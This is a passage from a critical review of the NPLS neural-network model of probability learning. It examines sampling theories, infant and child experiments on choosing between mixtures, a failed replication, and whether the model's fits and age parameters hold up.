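Choices alone may not reveal whether a learner has poor estimates or a low β. The 2022 paper models an experiment in which chimpanzees, who preferred peanuts to carrot pieces, chose between samples from two mixtures of these foods. Human adults did a similar task with marbles. On the easiest problem, with proportions of 80% and 20%, the simulated chimpanzees chose correctly about 70% of the time and the simulated humans about 80%. The modellers produced this gap by making the chimpanzees' networks learn less accurately. But if both species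 had learned the proportions perfectly, a β of 1.4 for chimpanzees and 2.3 for humans would have given the same result. The paper accepts that humans may simply be better at using what they know.

Cutting the random walk short also acts much like lowering β. After a single step from a randomly chosen jar, the walk is on the 75% jar about 66% of the time, compared with 73% in the long run. When Shultz and Nobandegani shortened the walk for a similar pair, the choice rate fell from 72% to 65%. They conclude that the model still matches accurately, because its choice rates across their four pairs of jars had a correlation of 0.993 with exact matching. But a correlation stays high when all the rates shrink towards 50% together, so it is poor evidence of matching.

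### The case for sampling

Many psychologists favour sampling because exact Bayesian reasoning requires a sum over every hypothesis, and there can be far too many to go through before each decision. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) note in *One and Done?* that six variables can form more than 3 million different causal structures, and that there are more than 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups. Statisticians and computer scientists often solve the same problem by sampling, so Vul and colleagues suggest that the mind may do so too.

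Sampling would also explain why people's answers vary. In one study, people guessed the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the Bayesian answer, but individual guesses were spread out much like the plausible baking times. In another study, more than 100 people learned to sort items into two categories. A Bayesian model that averaged over all possible sorting rules predicted the group's responses almost perfectly, but it predicted individual response patterns badly. Each person seemed to have adopted one or a few rules, and more people adopted the more probable rules.

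Critics replied that a mind using so few samples is hardly Bayesian. Statisticians typically draw hundreds or thousands, and Michael Mozer and colleagues argued in 2008 that a model with only two samples per person is a different kind of theory. Vul and colleagues answered that samples take time, and that a person who decides quickly can make more decisions.

Suppose a player in the game with the lights imagines one or more outcomes, each green with a probability of 0.7, and predicts the colour that comes up most often. With one sample, the player matches and is right 58% of the time. Accuracy rises to 61% with three samples, 63% with five, and 70% with an unlimited number. If responding takes as long as drawing ten samples, a player who draws one will make more correct predictions per minute than a player who draws three. Drawing three becomes better only when responding takes more than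 about 34 times as long as drawing a sample. Matching has this advantage only if the player can spend the time saved on further trials. In an experiment with a fixed number of trials, a quick player only finishes earlier.

The philosopher Thomas Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, uses sampling to explain what a degree of belief is. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey described a degree of belief as the extent to which a person is prepared to act on the belief. Icard instead describes it as a tendency inside the mind. A person has an intuitive model of the world that can generate possible situations, and their probability for an event is roughly the proportion of times the model would generate it. This answers the old objection that nobody could store a number for every possible proposition. For example, people readily judge that a room is more likely to contain a chair than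 a stove, and may reverse the judgment on hearing that it has a sink. On Icard's account, they need only a model that generates rooms, because the probabilities are implicit in what it generates. He does not extend the account to explicit calculation, such as a government's analysis of an investment. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, apply a related idea to the probabilities that people state as numbers.

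These arguments give little support to the sampling step in NPLS. They apply when a probability requires too much computation, but a trained NPLS network produces the probability for each jar in a single pass. Comparing the two outputs and taking the larger would be quicker than a random walk and would earn more. On problems this small, the sampling step therefore serves to reproduce behaviour, not to save computation. It could save computation in tasks with very many possible inputs, for which Nobandegani and Shultz designed the method.

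Variable behaviour is also weak evidence for sampling. Gershman and Beck (2017), in *Complex Probabilistic Inference*, point out that it can arise from a deterministic process that starts at a random point or approximates badly. They also cite evidence that people's responses can fall between matching the probabilities and always choosing the most probable answer. A sampler can produce such responses if it has a setting like β, known in statistics as an inverse temperature. But because this setting can produce anything from chance to maximizing, the model predicts little unless the setting's value is fixed independently of the choices.

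### How neurons might sample

In one family of proposals that Gershman and Beck review, a neuron's activity at a given moment represents one sampled value. Lars Buesing and colleagues showed that a network of such neurons can carry out MCMC sampling for variables that are either on or off. When a neuron spikes, its variable turns on for a short time, then turns off unless the neuron spikes again. Cristina Savin and Sophie Denève developed a version for continuous quantities using Langevin sampling, a form of MCMC in which the slope of the target distribution steers the random walk towards more probable values.

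In the rival family of proposals, a large population of neurons jointly represents the parameters of a whole distribution, such as its mean and spread. Neural noise is a nuisance in these schemes, and averaging over the population removes most of it. Gershman and Beck consider it an open question whether the brain uses this scheme or sampling, and think it may use both. Sampling offers a natural explanation of why neurons respond so variably. But it requires precisely tuned noise, and when they wrote, nobody had a concrete proposal for the source of that noise, a gap the noisy threshold unit shares.

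Shultz and Nobandegani cite the work on Langevin sampling as evidence that the brain could implement NPLS, but their infant simulations use the plain Metropolis–Hastings algorithm with random proposals. Langevin sampling uses the slope of the output, or how much it changes when the input changes slightly. This slope has no obvious meaning when the input is a number arbitrarily assigned to a jar. Nobandegani and Shultz calculate the slopes either by backpropagation, which SDCC was supposed to make unnecessary, or by changing each input slightly and observing the effect on the output. The proposed neural implementations therefore show that networks of neurons could sample in some form, but they don't describe a circuit for NPLS's choices.

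## Simulations of infants, and how firm the infant findings are

Shultz and Nobandegani built NPLS to explain two kinds of infant experiment. In one, experimenters time how long a baby looks at a likely or an unlikely event. In the other, a baby moves towards one of two cups. They take looking time as a sign of surprise, which they model as the network's error, and they simulate the choice of cup by sampling.

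### Surprise at an unlikely sample

The psychologists Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia (2008) tested 8-month-olds with a large box of ping-pong balls, mostly red or mostly white. In one set of experiments, the infants looked into the open box for five seconds. The experimenter then closed it, shook it, shut her eyes and drew out five balls one at a time. On some trials she drew four red balls and one white, and on others one red and four white. The infants looked longer when most of the sample was the colour that was less common in the box. In the other set, the experimenter drew the five balls from a closed box, and the infants looked longer if the box then turned out to contain mostly the colour that was less common in the sample.

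To simulate this, Shultz and Nobandegani trained networks on one part of the scene, such as the box, and measured their squared error on the other part. For a box that is 80% red, the trained network outputs 0.8. A sample of four red balls and one white then gives an error of 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.8, while a sample of one red and four white gives 0.2² + 4 × 0.8² = 2.6. The mostly white box gives the same errors, so the totals are 1.6 for the expected samples and 5.2 for the unexpected ones. The difference, 3.6, equals the average that Shultz and Nobandegani report for their 20 networks.

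Any accurate learner would reproduce the direction of the result, because it follows from an accurate estimate and the definition of surprise. The model has no rule for converting error into seconds of looking, so it does not predict the size of the effect in infants. Shultz and Nobandegani say that their networks show a stronger effect than the infants did, and suggest that less accurate learning would bring the two closer.

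NPLS also doesn't represent how the experimenter draws the balls. *The Probable and the Possible at 12 Months* (Cesana-Arlotti, Téglás and Bonatti, 2012) cites a study in which infants connected a sample with its box only when the experimenter drew the balls at random. Shultz and Nobandegani's coding of the task gives the network only the box's number and the colours of the balls, so its error would be the same if the experimenter looked into the box and picked out the white balls on purpose.

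Other looking-time studies have had mixed results. Denison, Reed and Xu (2012) found the effect at 6 months but not at 4.5 months, a difference that NPLS attributes to how deeply the infants learn. Kayhan, Gredeback and Lindskog (2017) used eye-tracking and found that infants distinguished two events shown together by their relative likelihood.

*Infants' Looking to Surprising Events* (Yeung, Denison and Johnson, 2016) tested the strongest possible contrast by showing 19 infants aged 8 to 11 months a ball drawn from a box in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the balls had that colour. A perfectly trained NPLS network would have errors of 1, 0.25 and 0 for these draws, but the infants looked at the scene for about the same total time in all three cases. They differed only in where they looked. After the impossible (0%) draw, they spent more time on the ball and its box than on the other boxes, and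 this pattern was weaker after the other draws. Total looking time can therefore miss a reaction, which makes both positive and null results from this measure harder to interpret.

### Choosing between two cups

Stephanie Denison and Fei Xu (2010) tested whether infants of 12 to 14 months use probabilities to guide their choices. Each infant first chose between a pink and a black toy lollipop, to show which colour they preferred. The infant then saw two jars of 50 lollipops, one with four pink for every black and the other with the opposite ratio. The experimenter took one lollipop from each jar, keeping its colour hidden, and put each in a separate opaque cup. Seventy-eight percent of the infants searched the cup containing the lollipop from the jar with the higher proportion of their preferred colour. The published test statistic corresponds to 25 infants out of 32.

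The better jar in that experiment also held more of the preferred lollipops, so infants could have succeeded by comparing amounts. In 2014, Denison and Xu reported four more experiments with 10- to 12-month-olds that separated amounts from proportions. In the first, each jar held 12 preferred objects. In the second, the worse jar held 24 preferred objects to the better jar's 16. The third used neutral objects to test whether infants were only avoiding the kind they disliked. The fourth made the difference in proportions much smaller.

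Shultz and Nobandegani trained 20 networks on each pair of jars. The networks learned the proportions almost perfectly, and the sampler then chose a jar. The last three columns of the table show how often each chooser picked the better jar. Shultz and Nobandegani give the infants' figures in their shorter paper.

| Experiment | Better jar (preferred : other) | Worse jar (preferred : other) | True proportions | Exact matching | Infants | NPLS |
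|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:4 | 12:36 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 16:4 | 24:96 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 8:14 | 8:72 | 0.36 and 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 60:15 | 60:40 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Both NPLS and the infants favored the better jar in every experiment. In the 2010 experiment, the model's rate of choosing it was 77% and the infants' was 78%. The model fits the fourth 2014 experiment worst. Both matching and NPLS predict that infants should do only slightly better than chance when the proportions are 0.80 and 0.60, but the infants did almost as well as in the earlier experiments.

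### How good the fit is

Shultz and Nobandegani summarize the fit with a correlation of 0.958 between the infants' choices and those of NPLS. They calculated it from eight pairs of numbers, two from each experiment, one for the rate of choosing the better jar and one for the worse. The second rate is always 1 minus the first, so there are only four separate results. The rounded figures in the table give a correlation of 0.957.

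A correlation does not measure how far apart two sets of numbers are, and including both jars makes a high value very easy to obtain. A model that chose the better jar 75% of the time in every experiment, whatever the jars contained, would have a correlation of 0.994 with the infants' choices, which is higher than that of NPLS. The correlation would be the same if the model chose the better jar 51% of the time.

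Squared error is a better test here because it depends on the distance between each prediction and the result. Its sum over the four experiments is 0.029 for NPLS, 0.021 for exact matching and 0.003 for a constant guess of 75%. The 75% guess has an unfair advantage because it is the average of the infants' results. But a constant guess of 78%, taken from the 2010 experiment, has an error of only 0.007.

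The correlation also doesn't show the effect of cutting the sampler's random walk short, which moves all the choice rates towards 50%. When the burn-in was cut from 1,000 samples to one, the correlation with the infants' choices rose from 0.953 to 0.966, but the published figures imply that the squared error also rose, from 0.030 to 0.063.

The experiments were too small for any of these comparisons to settle which model is right. Placì and colleagues report 24 infants in the first experiment. The rates in the other three correspond to 19, 18 and 17 infants out of 24, so those experiments were probably the same size. Each infant chose once, so the highest and lowest results differ by two infants, and chance alone typically shifts a count like this by about two.

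A result of 18 infants out of 24 has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 90%. In the fourth experiment, if the true rate were the 56% that NPLS predicts, 17 or more of the 24 infants would still choose the better jar about one time in ten. An experiment would need roughly 80 infants to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 71% from one of 56%.

The four experiments are much more informative together. If each had 24 infants, 72 out of 96 (75%) chose the better jar, with an interval of about 65% to 83%. That is strong evidence that infants did better than chance in this procedure. A matching model predicts that their success would vary with the odds, but the results do not show whether it did.

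The infant results also cannot show that any individual infant was matching probabilities. A group rate of 75% could mean either that every infant had a 75% chance of choosing the better cup, or that half of the infants knew which cup was better and always chose it while the other half guessed. Shultz and Nobandegani say that sampling explains why infants differed in their choices, but testing this would require several choices from each infant.

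### Proportions or amounts

In all four experiments, the worse jar held more of the objects that the infant had not chosen: 36 against 4 in the better jar, then 96 against 4, 72 against 14 and 40 against 15. An infant who avoided the jar with more of these objects would have picked the better jar every time. Denison and Xu tried to rule this out by replacing some disliked objects with neutral ones, but Shultz and Nobandegani observe that the neutral objects were still not the preferred ones.

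They propose a cleaner test with two pairs of jars. In the first pair, the ratios of wanted to unwanted objects are 10:10 and 5:5, so the proportions are equal but the first jar has more unwanted objects. In the second pair, the ratios are 20:5 and 5:5, so the proportions differ but the number of unwanted objects is the same. NPLS learned 0.5 for both jars in the first pair, and 0.8 and 0.5 for those in the second. An infant who uses proportions should therefore prefer one jar over the other only in the second pair, while an infant who avoids unwanted objects should do so only in the first.

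Placì and colleagues raise a different problem with the second experiment. The worse jar held 24 preferred lollipops among 96 others, and many of the 24 may have been hidden from view. If an infant could see 15 lollipops at the front of each jar, in the same proportions as the whole, 12 would be preferred ones in the better jar and 3 in the worse jar. An infant who compared these visible amounts would choose the better jar, even though the worse jar held more preferred lollipops in total.

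Shultz and Nobandegani ran simulations with reduced ratios to allow for infants who don't take in every object. In the reduced jars, the numbers of preferred objects are 3 and 1 for the first experiment, 4 and 1 for the second and third, and 4 and 3 for the fourth. The better jar has more preferred objects every time, so amounts and proportions lead to the same choice. They acknowledge that the reduction removes the feature that separated the two. The reduction makes the learning task realistic for a baby, but if infants do take in only some of the objects, the experiments are weaker evidence that they use proportions at all.

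### A failed replication

Placì and colleagues repeated the choice task with 34 infants of about 12 months and 34 children aged three and four, using plastic eggs instead of lollipops. The blue eggs had cartoon eyes and contained a finger puppet, and the white ones were empty. One box held 9 blue eggs and 3 white, and the other 16 blue and 48 white. The second box had a lower proportion of blue eggs but a larger number of them, as the worse box did in Denison and Xu's second experiment.

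The design dealt with two weaknesses of the original. The boxes were wide enough for children to see all the eggs, and the parents wore opaque glasses. In the lollipop experiments, parents could see the jars while they held their infants, and might have unintentionally nudged them towards the right cup.

Of the 34 infants, 17 chose the cup from the better box, as did 18 of the 34 older children. Guessing would produce 17 in each group on average. The study had a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first lollipop experiment. The proportions in the two boxes were 75% and 25%, for which NPLS with β = 2 predicts a success rate of 73%. This is above the 95% intervals for both the infants (32% to 68%) and the older children (35% to 70%).

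The infants' result is hard to interpret because they also failed a control test that involved no uncertainty. One box held only blue eggs and the other only white eggs, yet just 18 of 31 infants chose the cup that was sure to contain a blue one. They may not have wanted the blue eggs very much. The researchers had excluded 28 of 62 infants for picking the empty white egg in an earlier preference trial, but the remaining 34 could include many who had picked the blue egg by chance.

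The same criticism may apply to the original studies, which also inferred each infant's preference from a single choice. Placì and colleagues also had their infants reach for a cup instead of crawling to it, and showed them the two boxes one after the other, but doubted that either change made the task much harder.

The older children's failure is more informative. They clearly preferred the blue eggs, since only one of 35 picked a white egg in the preference trial. In the control test, 24 of 34 passed, but only 14 of those 24 chose correctly when the boxes were mixed. Some children may have expected the experimenter to trick them.

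But the failure also agrees with earlier work. Placì and colleagues describe three experiments from 2016 in which Vittorio Girotto and colleagues found that three- and four-year-olds could not choose between mixtures by their proportions. In one experiment, a machine made the draw, which should have removed any suspicion of a trick. About 90% of the three-year-olds in that experiment succeeded when the outcome was certain, but they still performed at chance when they had to compare proportions.

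It would be surprising if babies could solve a problem that three-year-olds cannot, though performance can dip during development, and Placì and colleagues acknowledge that preschoolers may have other goals during the task. They also note that great apes, capuchin monkeys and keas have succeeded in similar tasks, which could mean that the method suits animals better than children. But they add that the animals might also have been comparing visible amounts, especially since the objects were food.

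NPLS does not easily explain this order of results. It models growing older as learning more accurately, so it predicts that three-year-olds will do at least as well as babies. Lowering β for preschoolers would reproduce their failure but would not explain why they are worse at using what they know.

The evidence from choices therefore conflicts. If the original experiments had 24 infants each, their combined result of 72 out of 96 differs from 17 out of 34 by more than chance would usually produce, so differences in the methods or samples probably contributed.

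Many laboratories running the same procedure could find out how firm the infant findings on probability are. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a project of this kind on a different finding, that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who hinders it. The combined data gave evidence against that preference. This result has no direct bearing on probability, but the project shows that laboratories can coordinate large studies of infants' choices, and that a well-known finding may not replicate in one.

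### Three to one and twelve to four

Because NPLS responds only to proportions, it should treat jars of 3:1 and 12:4 alike. Téglás, Ibanez-Lillo and colleagues (2015) had already tested something very similar in *Numerical representations and intuitions of probabilities at 12 months*. They showed 12-month-olds films of objects bouncing inside a container like a lottery machine. A screen hid the objects for two seconds, and then one came out.

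With three objects of one kind and one of another, 20 infants looked for an average of 14.9 seconds when the single object came out and 11.5 seconds when one of the three did. With 12 objects of one kind and 4 of another, another 20 infants looked for an average of 12.5 seconds at the rarer kind and 13 seconds at the more common one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A network trained on either scene would estimate the probability of the more common kind as 0.75, so the rarer kind would be equally unexpected in both.

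Téglás and colleagues ran a third experiment to check whether 16 moving objects had overwhelmed the infants. It used 16 larger objects that crowded the container. Just before the screen appeared, the objects separated by kind into two layers, one near the exit and one far from it. The infants looked longest when one of the four rarer objects came out even though the 12 others had been blocking its path. They could evidently follow a scene with 16 objects when they could use the objects' positions.

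Téglás and colleagues explain the difference by a limit on how many objects infants can track individually, about three or four of each kind. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues had proposed that infants' sense of probability comes from representing the possible outcomes. On this theory, a baby who sees three yellow objects and one blue one represents four possible outcomes, and expects yellow because it comes out in three of them. With 16 objects there are too many outcomes to represent separately, so the baby forms no expectation.

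A defender of NPLS could accept this limit but argue that it arises before learning begins. The network is trained on objects that the infant has already picked out one by one, so if infants can't do this for 12 moving objects, the network never receives the right data. But this defence conflicts with the model's account of the lollipop jars, which held far more than 12 objects.

Téglás and colleagues suggest several ways to reconcile their result with the 2010 lollipop experiment. The lollipops stayed still and in view, so infants didn't have to remember them. Choosing may also draw on different abilities from looking. Or the infants may have used a rough idea such as "most of these are pink", which is enough to choose a jar without any sense of probability.

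The 2014 experiments count somewhat against this last suggestion. In the first two, the preferred objects were a majority in only one jar, but in the third they were a minority in both jars, and in the fourth a majority in both. Infants who could tell only whether most of the objects were the preferred kind would have had to guess in the last two experiments. As reported above, 18 of 24 infants chose the better jar in the third experiment and 17 of 24 in the fourth. If infants were guessing, results at least this far from half, in either direction, would occur about 2% and 6% of the time, respectively. This is moderate evidence that infants used a finer distinction than "most", if the procedure was sound.

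NPLS has also had some success with films of this kind. In an experiment published in 2011, Téglás and others showed 12-month-olds three blue balls and one red, and varied how long a screen hid them before one came out. When the screen hid the balls for an instant, the infants expected the ball that had been nearest the exit to come out. After two seconds they expected a ball of the more common colour, and after one second they used both cues.

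Nobandegani and Shultz (2023), in *Neural Network Modeling of Pure Reasoning in Preverbal Infants*, simulated the infant experiment with two networks. One learned that the more common colour comes out 75% of the time, and the other learned the same about the nearest ball. The model's error correlated at 0.94 with the infants' looking times across the 12 conditions. An earlier Bayesian model that simulated the balls' movements had the same correlation.

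The model does not learn the most interesting part of the infants' behaviour, their switch from position to colour. Nobandegani and Shultz built it in by using only the position network for the shortest delay, only the colour network for the longest, and the average of the two for the delay in between. They reasonably justify this rule by pointing out that balls barely move in an instant and become well mixed in two seconds. They also chose the 75% figure for the position network themselves, because no data existed on what infants expect. The simulation used only four balls, so it does not address the failure with 16.

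### One imagined outcome

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey (2020) proposed a simpler account of what young children do, which Liu and Su (2026) describe in *Understanding the Uncertainties*, a review of research on how children represent probability. On this account, a child imagines one possible outcome at random until about the age of three. Later, children consider all the possibilities together and understand that only one can happen.

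This account can explain many of the infant results. A baby watching a container with three yellow objects and one blue one would imagine yellow three times out of four. A blue object would then surprise most babies and a yellow one only a few, so babies would look longer at blue on average, even though none of them had represented a probability.

It also yields figures for the lollipop experiments, with one added assumption. Suppose that an infant imagines one draw from each jar, goes to the cup with the preferred colour if only one of them has it, and otherwise guesses. If the proportions are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance of choosing the better jar is

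½ + (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ 2

For the four experiments this gives 0.75, 0.80, 0.63 and 0.60. The squared error is 0.026, slightly lower than the 0.029 for NPLS, and there is no β to set. The difference means nothing with so few infants, but the fit shows that infants could make these choices without having learned a probability for each jar. They would only need to imagine draws in a way that reflects what is in the jar.

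The account has trouble with some of the same results as NPLS. In this form it predicts 75% success for the boxes of eggs, where infants and preschoolers were at chance. It also predicts perfect success in the control test, because every imagined draw from a box of blue eggs is blue.

It is difficult to tell from children's choices alone whether they imagine a single outcome or represent several. Suppose one prize is certainly in cup A, and another is in either cup B or cup C. A child who imagines the second prize in B, and takes this as fact, has no reason to prefer A to B and will choose A about half the time. A child who knows the odds will always choose A if she picks the most likely cup, but will choose it half the time if she picks each cup in proportion to its chance of holding a prize, because the chances are 1, ½ and ½. A fairer test lets children prepare for two outcomes at once,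 for example by holding a hand under each of two openings from which a ball might fall.

Other researchers dispute that three-year-olds are limited in this way. In a 2024 paper that Liu and Su list, Turan-Kucuk and Kibbe concluded that three-year-olds have more difficulty representing several possible plans than several possible events. In 2025, Turan-Kucuk and Kibbe reported that three- and four-year-olds can represent two mutually exclusive identities for the same thing.

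*Infant Statisticians*, by proponents of infant statistics, compares explanations based on logic, probability and simple shortcuts, and argues that inferences between samples and populations best explain the evidence as a whole. Liu and Su instead suggest that children need two abilities: understanding that several outcomes are possible, and estimating how common each is. NPLS models only the second, and the experiments with 16 moving objects and with preschoolers raise doubts about how early children can use that ability.

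## Simulations of children: frequency errors and change with age

School-age children can make many choices in one sitting, so experimenters can measure how accuracy changes with difficulty. O'Grady and Xu (2020) did this in two experiments, reported in *The Development of Nonsymbolic Probability Judgments in Children*. Children saw pictures of two trays of marbles and were asked to choose the tray more likely to give a marble of a target colour on one random draw.

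The difficulty of a problem depended on its ratio of ratios, the proportion of target marbles in the better tray divided by the proportion in the worse one. For example, trays with 70% and 20% target marbles have a ratio of 3.5. The experiments used ratios from 1.1, where the trays are almost equally good, to 14.

| Condition | Contents of the trays | Ages |
|---|---|---|
| Total equal | The same total number of marbles in each | 6 to 12 |
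| Target equal | The same number of target marbles, with more of the other colour in the worse tray | 6 and 7 |
| Frequency versus probability | More target marbles in the worse tray, but a lower proportion of them | 8 to 12 |

The first experiment had 24 six-year-olds and 24 seven-year-olds. The second had 130 children, whom Wang, Shultz and Nobandegani count as 40 eight-year-olds, 50 ten-year-olds and 40 twelve-year-olds, although O'Grady and Xu give the range as 7 to 12 in their summary. Accuracy rose with age and with the ratio of ratios. In the frequency-versus-probability condition, however, when the two proportions were close, the children tended to choose the wrong tray, which had more target marbles.

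Suppose one tray has 2 target marbles and 1 other, and a second has 3 target marbles and 4 others. The chance of drawing a target is 2/3, or 0.67, from the first tray and 3/7, or 0.43, from the second, so the ratio of ratios is 1.56. A child who compares proportions picks the first tray, while one who counts only target marbles picks the second.

### Where the frequency error comes from in the model

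In *A Computational Model of Children's Learning and Use of Probabilities*, Wang, Shultz and Nobandegani simulated both experiments with one NPLS network for each child. If a network learned the proportions in the example perfectly, NPLS with a damping factor (β) of 2 would choose the first tray 61% of the time.

In this form, NPLS cannot reproduce the children's error. The sampler chooses the tray with the higher output more than half the time for any value of β, and if the network has learned nothing, the choice is random. Accuracy can therefore fall to 50% but no lower, whereas the children scored below 50% on the hardest problems.

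Wang and colleagues produce the error by adding two things. The first is a way of coding the trays that leaves out the non-target marbles, borrowed from a network model of number comparison. In the example, a network using this coding compares only 2 with 3 and favours the second tray. The second is a straight line for the chance of choosing by frequency, which is high when the ratio of ratios is small and falls as it grows. They made the line steeper for the older groups because the older children's accuracy had risen faster.

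If *F* is the chance of using frequency, the simulated accuracy is

(1 − *F*) × (accuracy when choosing by proportion) + *F* × (accuracy when choosing by frequency)

In this condition the tray with more target marbles is always the wrong one, so the last accuracy is close to zero. The simulated eight-year-olds were right about 20% of the time at a ratio of 1.1 and 60% at a ratio of 9.5. In the total-equal condition, where frequency and proportion agree, their accuracy was about 50% and 90% at those ratios. *F* has to be about 0.6 to lower accuracy from 50% to 20%, and about a third to lower it from 90% to 60%.

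The correlations between the simulated and the real choices are 0.90 for the eight-year-olds and 0.94 for both older groups. They largely measure how well the line was drawn. The simulated accuracies in this condition lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the ratio, so two well-chosen numbers for each age group would fit the children about as well without a network. Nothing in the networks' training makes them favour frequency on hard problems, and a line sloping the other way would have made the simulated children favour it on easy ones.

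The line also needs explaining. It makes the chance of using frequency depend on the ratio of the two proportions, so a child would have to compare the proportions before deciding whether to rely on them. A child who could do that would usually know which tray was better. One could repair the account by supposing that children use frequency instead when their sense of the proportions is too vague to decide, but NPLS has no measure of confidence that could trigger the switch.

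Shultz and Nobandegani did not need such a line in their 2022 simulation of chimpanzees and human adults, even though the better collection always had half as many of the wanted items as the worse one. A single model for all ages and species therefore depends on applying the frequency rule to one set of experiments but not to another.

### Score-threshold as age

Wang and colleagues represented age with the score-threshold, which is the error that SDCC tolerates in an output. They set it at 0.53 for six-year-olds and lowered it by 0.01 for each older group, assuming that older children learn more deeply.

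Changes this small can matter because the targets are 0 and 1, so an output of 0.5 is 0.5 away from both. With a threshold of 0.53, any output between 0.47 and 0.53 counts as correct for both target and non-target marbles. A new network has small random weights, so its outputs often start near 0.5. If the outputs for both trays are in this range, SDCC can stop before the network has learned any difference between the trays.

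With a threshold below 0.5, no output can be correct for both a 1 and a 0, so training continues until progress stalls. By then the outputs are usually accurate, and lowering the threshold further makes almost no difference. When Shultz and Nobandegani trained networks without hidden units at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.001, the average weights were nearly identical (for example, biases of 4.12 and 4.10).

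Changing the score-threshold therefore mainly changes how many networks learn the correct proportions, not how accurately each one learns them. At 0.53, the average output for a jar with four target objects in five was 0.76, with a standard deviation between networks of about 0.10. This is roughly the result expected if 17 of the 20 networks had learned the correct value of 0.8 and three had stopped near 0.5. On this reading, a less accurate age group is a mixture of children who have learned the proportions well and children who have learned nothing, which seems an unrealistic description of typical six-year-olds.

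The simulation of younger infants shows the switch most clearly. Denison, Reed and Xu, in *The emergence of probabilistic reasoning in very young infants*, tested 16 infants aged 6 months and 16 aged 4.5 months. Two boxes stayed on the stage, one with 60 pink balls and 15 yellow, the other with the reverse. The experimenter drew five balls from one box, then uncovered both. The older infants looked for an average of 8.6 seconds when the sample was improbable and 6.0 seconds when it was probable. The younger infants looked for 6.1 and 7.5 seconds respectively, a difference well within chance.

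Shultz and Nobandegani used a threshold of 0.5 for the older infants and 0.63 for the younger. At 0.63, any output from 0.37 to 0.63 counts as correct for both colours. The networks with this threshold added no hidden units, and their outputs for the two boxes differed by only 0.03 on average. The networks with a threshold of 0.5 added three hidden units and learned the full difference of 0.6. The simulation shows that a learner who stops learning too soon will not be surprised by an improbable sample, but the modellers chose the threshold to make the younger group stop early.

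Attention could explain the infants' results equally well. While the experimenter drew the balls, the 4.5-month-olds looked longer at the other box than at the one she was drawing from. The eight 6-month-olds whose gaze Denison and colleagues coded looked at the two boxes for about the same time. An infant who misses where the balls came from has no reason to find any sample surprising, however well she has learned what the boxes contain.

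Put side by side, the thresholds from the different simulations do not form a scale of age.

| Learner | Score-threshold | Outputs correct for both 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Infants, 4.5 months | 0.63 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Infants, 6 months | 0.50 | 0.50 only |
| Children, 6 years | 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| Children, 7 years | 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Children, 8 years | 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Children, 10 years | 0.50 | 0.50 only |
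| Children, 12 years | 0.49 | none |
| Human adults | 0.50 | 0.50 only |
| Chimpanzees | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

Under these settings, a six-month-old learns as deeply as a ten-year-old or an adult, and more deeply than a six-year-old. The tasks differ, so the numbers may not be comparable, but in that case the threshold describes performance on a particular task, not the learner's age. Shultz and Nobandegani (2022) make a similar point when they describe depth of learning as a summary of attention, motivation and ability, which later work would have to separate.

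### Weber's law

According to Weber's law, how easily people can tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between them. Telling 10 dots from 20 is about as easy as telling 50 from 100. O'Grady and Xu explained their results partly by this law, because children did better when the ratio of ratios was larger. Wang and colleagues report the same effect in their simulation, where accuracy rises with the logarithm of the ratio.

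A rising curve is weak evidence for the law, which requires two problems with the same ratio to be equally hard. NPLS violates this requirement. Its choice rule depends on the difference between the two proportions and on their sum, so 0.8 against 0.4 is easier for the model than 0.2 against 0.1. Exact probability matching satisfies the law, because *p*₁ ÷ (*p*₁ + *p*₂) equals *r* ÷ (*r* + 1) for any two proportions with a ratio of *r*.

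| Proportions | Ratio of ratios | Exact matching | NPLS, β = 2 | NPLS, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 and 0.10 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 and 0.15 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 and 0.05 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The last two pairs come from an earlier experiment in *Do Simple Probability Judgments Rely on Integer Approximation?* (O'Grady, Griffiths and Xu, 2016), which tested adults with a procedure designed for children. For NPLS, the pair with a ratio of 10 is slightly harder than the pair with a ratio of 6, the opposite of what Weber's law implies, but the difference is too small to detect in practice. Comparing the first two pairs would be a better test, though a good chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 740 choices on each pair at β = 2, or about 160 at β = 5.

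The experiment by Johanna Eckert and colleagues (2018) with 24 chimpanzees and 144 adults cannot resolve this question, because they defined the ratio of ratios differently from O'Grady and Xu. They divided the number of wanted items in each collection by the number of unwanted ones. For collections of 28:7 and 56:224, this gives a ratio of ratios of 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16, whereas the ratio of the proportions, 0.8 and 0.2, is 4. A 16 in their study is therefore not comparable with a 14 in O'Grady and Xu's.

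In both species, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the ratio, which Eckert and colleagues took as a sign of Weber's law. But Shultz and Nobandegani point out that the proportion of wanted items in the better collection also rose with this logarithm, from 58% at the lowest ratio to 80% at the highest. The two proportions in each pair added up to almost 1, so someone who matched probabilities would produce the same curve. Shultz and Nobandegani recommend new experiments in which the two explanations predict different curves.

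The simulation of children also does not always follow a logarithmic curve. Such a curve accounts for over 95% of the variation in the simulated choices in the frequency-versus-probability condition, but only about 40% to 44% for the simulated seven-year-olds.

### Number sense or whole-number bias

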